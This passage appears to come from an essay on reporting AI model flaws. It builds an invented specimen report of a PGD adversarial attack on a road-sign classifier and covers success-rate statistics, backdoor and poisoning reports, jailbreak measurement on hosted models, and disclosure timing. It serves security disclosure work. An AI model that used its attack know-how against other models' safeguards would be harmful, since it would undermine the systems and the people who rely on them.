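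The most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable effect on security (eight cases) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five exclusions were for lack of reproducibility. Meta, for example, rules out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Four of the companies most open to AI reports make exceptions for excluded flaws if the reporter can reproduce them or provide a strong demonstration.

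Microsoft accepts reports of altered inputs that lead to a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A stored picture and a fixed set of weights will usually meet that standard. A sticker that fools a camera in 80 of 100 views may not, unless the reporter submits as the input one of the photographs that fooled the model.

### A specimen report

Suppose a university publishes a road-sign classifier along with its weights, training photographs and training program. A researcher finds that small changes to photographs of stop signs make it answer "speed limit". All the details of this case are invented, but a report on it could look like this:

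| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Road-sign classifier, version 1.0, released on 2 March 2026 |
| Exact model | SHA-256 hashes of the weights file and the preprocessing code |
| Running conditions | 32-bit arithmetic, one picture at a time; processor type and library versions listed |
| Policy violated | The manual promises that an attacker who changes each pixel by up to eight levels will succeed on less than 1% of clear stop signs |
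| Threat model | Attacker has the weights, may change each pixel by up to eight levels, and wants the answer "speed limit" |
| Inputs | 500 photographs of stop signs, all classified correctly before the attack, and one stored altered picture |
| Attack code | PGD with 100 steps and five random starts; exact version of the program and random seed included |
| Rule for success | "Speed limit" is the classifier's top answer |
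| Disclosure | Date sent to the university, other people informed, and planned date of publication |

For a hosted service, the researcher would replace the hashes with the service's address, the model name it displays, and the date and time of each attempt. The rest of the form would stay the same.

The results need a separate row for each question:

| Test | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
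|---|---|---|---|
| Stored picture on the released weights, on three machines | 3 of 3 | 100% | Not applicable |
| New attack on each of the 500 photographs, released weights | 460 of 500 | 92% | 89% to 94% |
| Stored picture on 20 retrained models | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| Unaltered photograph on the same 20 models | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| New attack on the same photograph, made for each of the 20 models | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
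| Stored picture on 20 models with another architecture | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |

The first row has no interval because every run uses the same picture and weights. Those runs check that the result does not depend on one machine. The unaltered photograph is a control. Without it, the 14 errors might only mean that the retrained models are bad at reading this sign. The new attacks show that the six models that resisted the stored picture are vulnerable too. If the university had tested only the stored picture on one of those six, it could have wrongly announced a fix.

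An outside researcher often can't retrain the model, because the supplier has not released the data or because training costs too much. The supplier may be able to fill in those rows instead. If nobody has done the test, the report should state that, since readers could mistake an empty row for a negative result.

A report of poisoned training data can use the same layout, with the poisoned items replacing the stored picture and each training run counting as an attempt. A report of a backdoor in a published weights file needs to include the file's hash, some inputs with and without the trigger, and a clean model's results on the same inputs.

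### What the interval covers

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. If p is the observed share of successes in n attempts, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.668 and each end is 0.187 away, which gives 48% to 85%. The middle is below 70% because the formula pulls results from small samples towards one half. A simpler formula found in many textbooks would give 50% to 90% here, but it fails at the extremes. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no failure were possible.

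The researcher trained the 20 models on the university's data with the same architecture and settings, drawing a new random seed each time. The interval therefore estimates the share that this one picture would fool, out of all the models this recipe could produce. If many researchers repeated the study with their own 20 seeds, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. A university about to release one retrained model can conclude that the old picture has between a roughly 50% and an 85% chance of fooling it.

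All 20 models have the same architecture, so the interval gives no information about other architectures. It reflects only the variation from changing the seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the photographs. Training 200 models of the same design would narrow the interval to between 63% and 76% if the rate stayed at 70%, but it would still apply only to that design. In the specimen, the rate for the other architecture is 15%, far outside either interval. The researcher could learn this only by training and testing models with that architecture. Learning the rate for a fine-tuned model, or one with new training data, would also require testing such models.

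### Publishing the input

A report that lets anyone repeat an attack also lets criminals repeat it. Souly and colleagues withheld their poisoned documents for this reason. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and their reporting form does not store reports by default.

The researcher can send the altered picture to the university privately and publish the rest of the report with the picture's hash. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the hash, but once the picture is released, anyone can confirm that it is the one in the report. A short trigger word is easier to discover, because an attacker could hash every word in a dictionary and look for a match. To prevent this, the researcher can add a long random string to the word before hashing it and keep the string secret until the word is released.

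Researchers who report software flaws often set a deadline and publish once it passes, even if the supplier hasn't issued a fix. Cattell and colleagues mention a team that found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. A deadline suits adversarial examples better than waiting for a fix, since a complete fix may never come.

How much secrecy helps depends on the flaw. When a classifier's weights are public, withholding one adversarial image gives little protection, because an attacker can make another with free software. Secrecy helps more with a backdoor, since outsiders may have no practical way to find the trigger. It can also help more with a closed product such as Face ID, where designing a mask that works takes skill and many attempts.

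### Hosted models that change before anyone can check

Users of a hosted model can't reproduce a problem once the supplier has fixed it, as Cattell and colleagues point out, so an accurate report could look like a false one.

Repeated attempts make this less of a problem. Suppose a researcher submits the same jailbreak 20 times and it works 12 times, but a month later it fails all 20 times. If the attempts are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of such an uneven split is below one in 10,000, so the researcher can be confident that the model, its filters or the way it runs has changed. They could conclude almost nothing from one success in March and one failure in April, because an attack that works half the time would often produce that result.

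The numbers are useful only if others trust them. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could repeat the attempts within a few days of receiving the report and publish its own count. The supplier could also keep the old weights and let an independent panel run the stored inputs on them. If the supplier refuses and nobody else has tested the model in time, outsiders have only the reporter's word and records. Reports of ordinary flaws in online services have the same problem, and security researchers still file them.

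Suppliers may not act even when a flaw is easy to check. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and others, who told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could mislead their language software. Boucher's group received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the flaw at the time.

### When can the report be closed?

An ordinary bug report is closed when the trigger stops working. A report of an attack's success rate has no such clear endpoint, because a fall from 92% to 40% could count as progress or as failure. Most of AVID's recent reports have this problem. The garak results are classed as measurements, meaning nobody has used a threshold or test to mark them as critical. All five of AVID's 2022 reports, which are about bias in language models, are classed as detections, meaning they have been marked this way.

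The threshold has to come from what the supplier promises about the product. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose supplier promises, in the model card, that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files in each large customer's data. This limit is clear but unsuited to attacks, because an attack can succeed every time without pushing the overall miss rate above 10%. If a customer receives 10,000 malicious files and the detector misses 500, the rate is 5%. If an attacker then sends 100 altered files and the detector misses them all, the rate rises only to 5.9%.

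The promise therefore has to cover inputs under attack, as in the specimen, where the manual sets a limit of 1% for a stated threat model. A supplier doesn't have to make such a promise. In another sample statement for a model card, Cattell and colleagues list adversarial examples in the L2 norm as a known vulnerability and advise against using the model for sensitive applications. That statement would put reports of such examples out of scope, but it would at least warn buyers.

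Once the limit is set, the university can calculate how much testing is enough to close the report. Suppose it retrains its classifier and attacks a random sample of new photographs. If every attack fails, 299 attacks are enough for 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times is just under 0.05. Twenty failures would be too few, since an attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. For a limit of one in 10,000, the university would need about 30,000 failures.

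These numbers apply only to the attack the university used. The university should therefore test the new version with an attack adapted to it, name that attack when it closes the report, and reopen the report if a stronger attack exceeds the limit.
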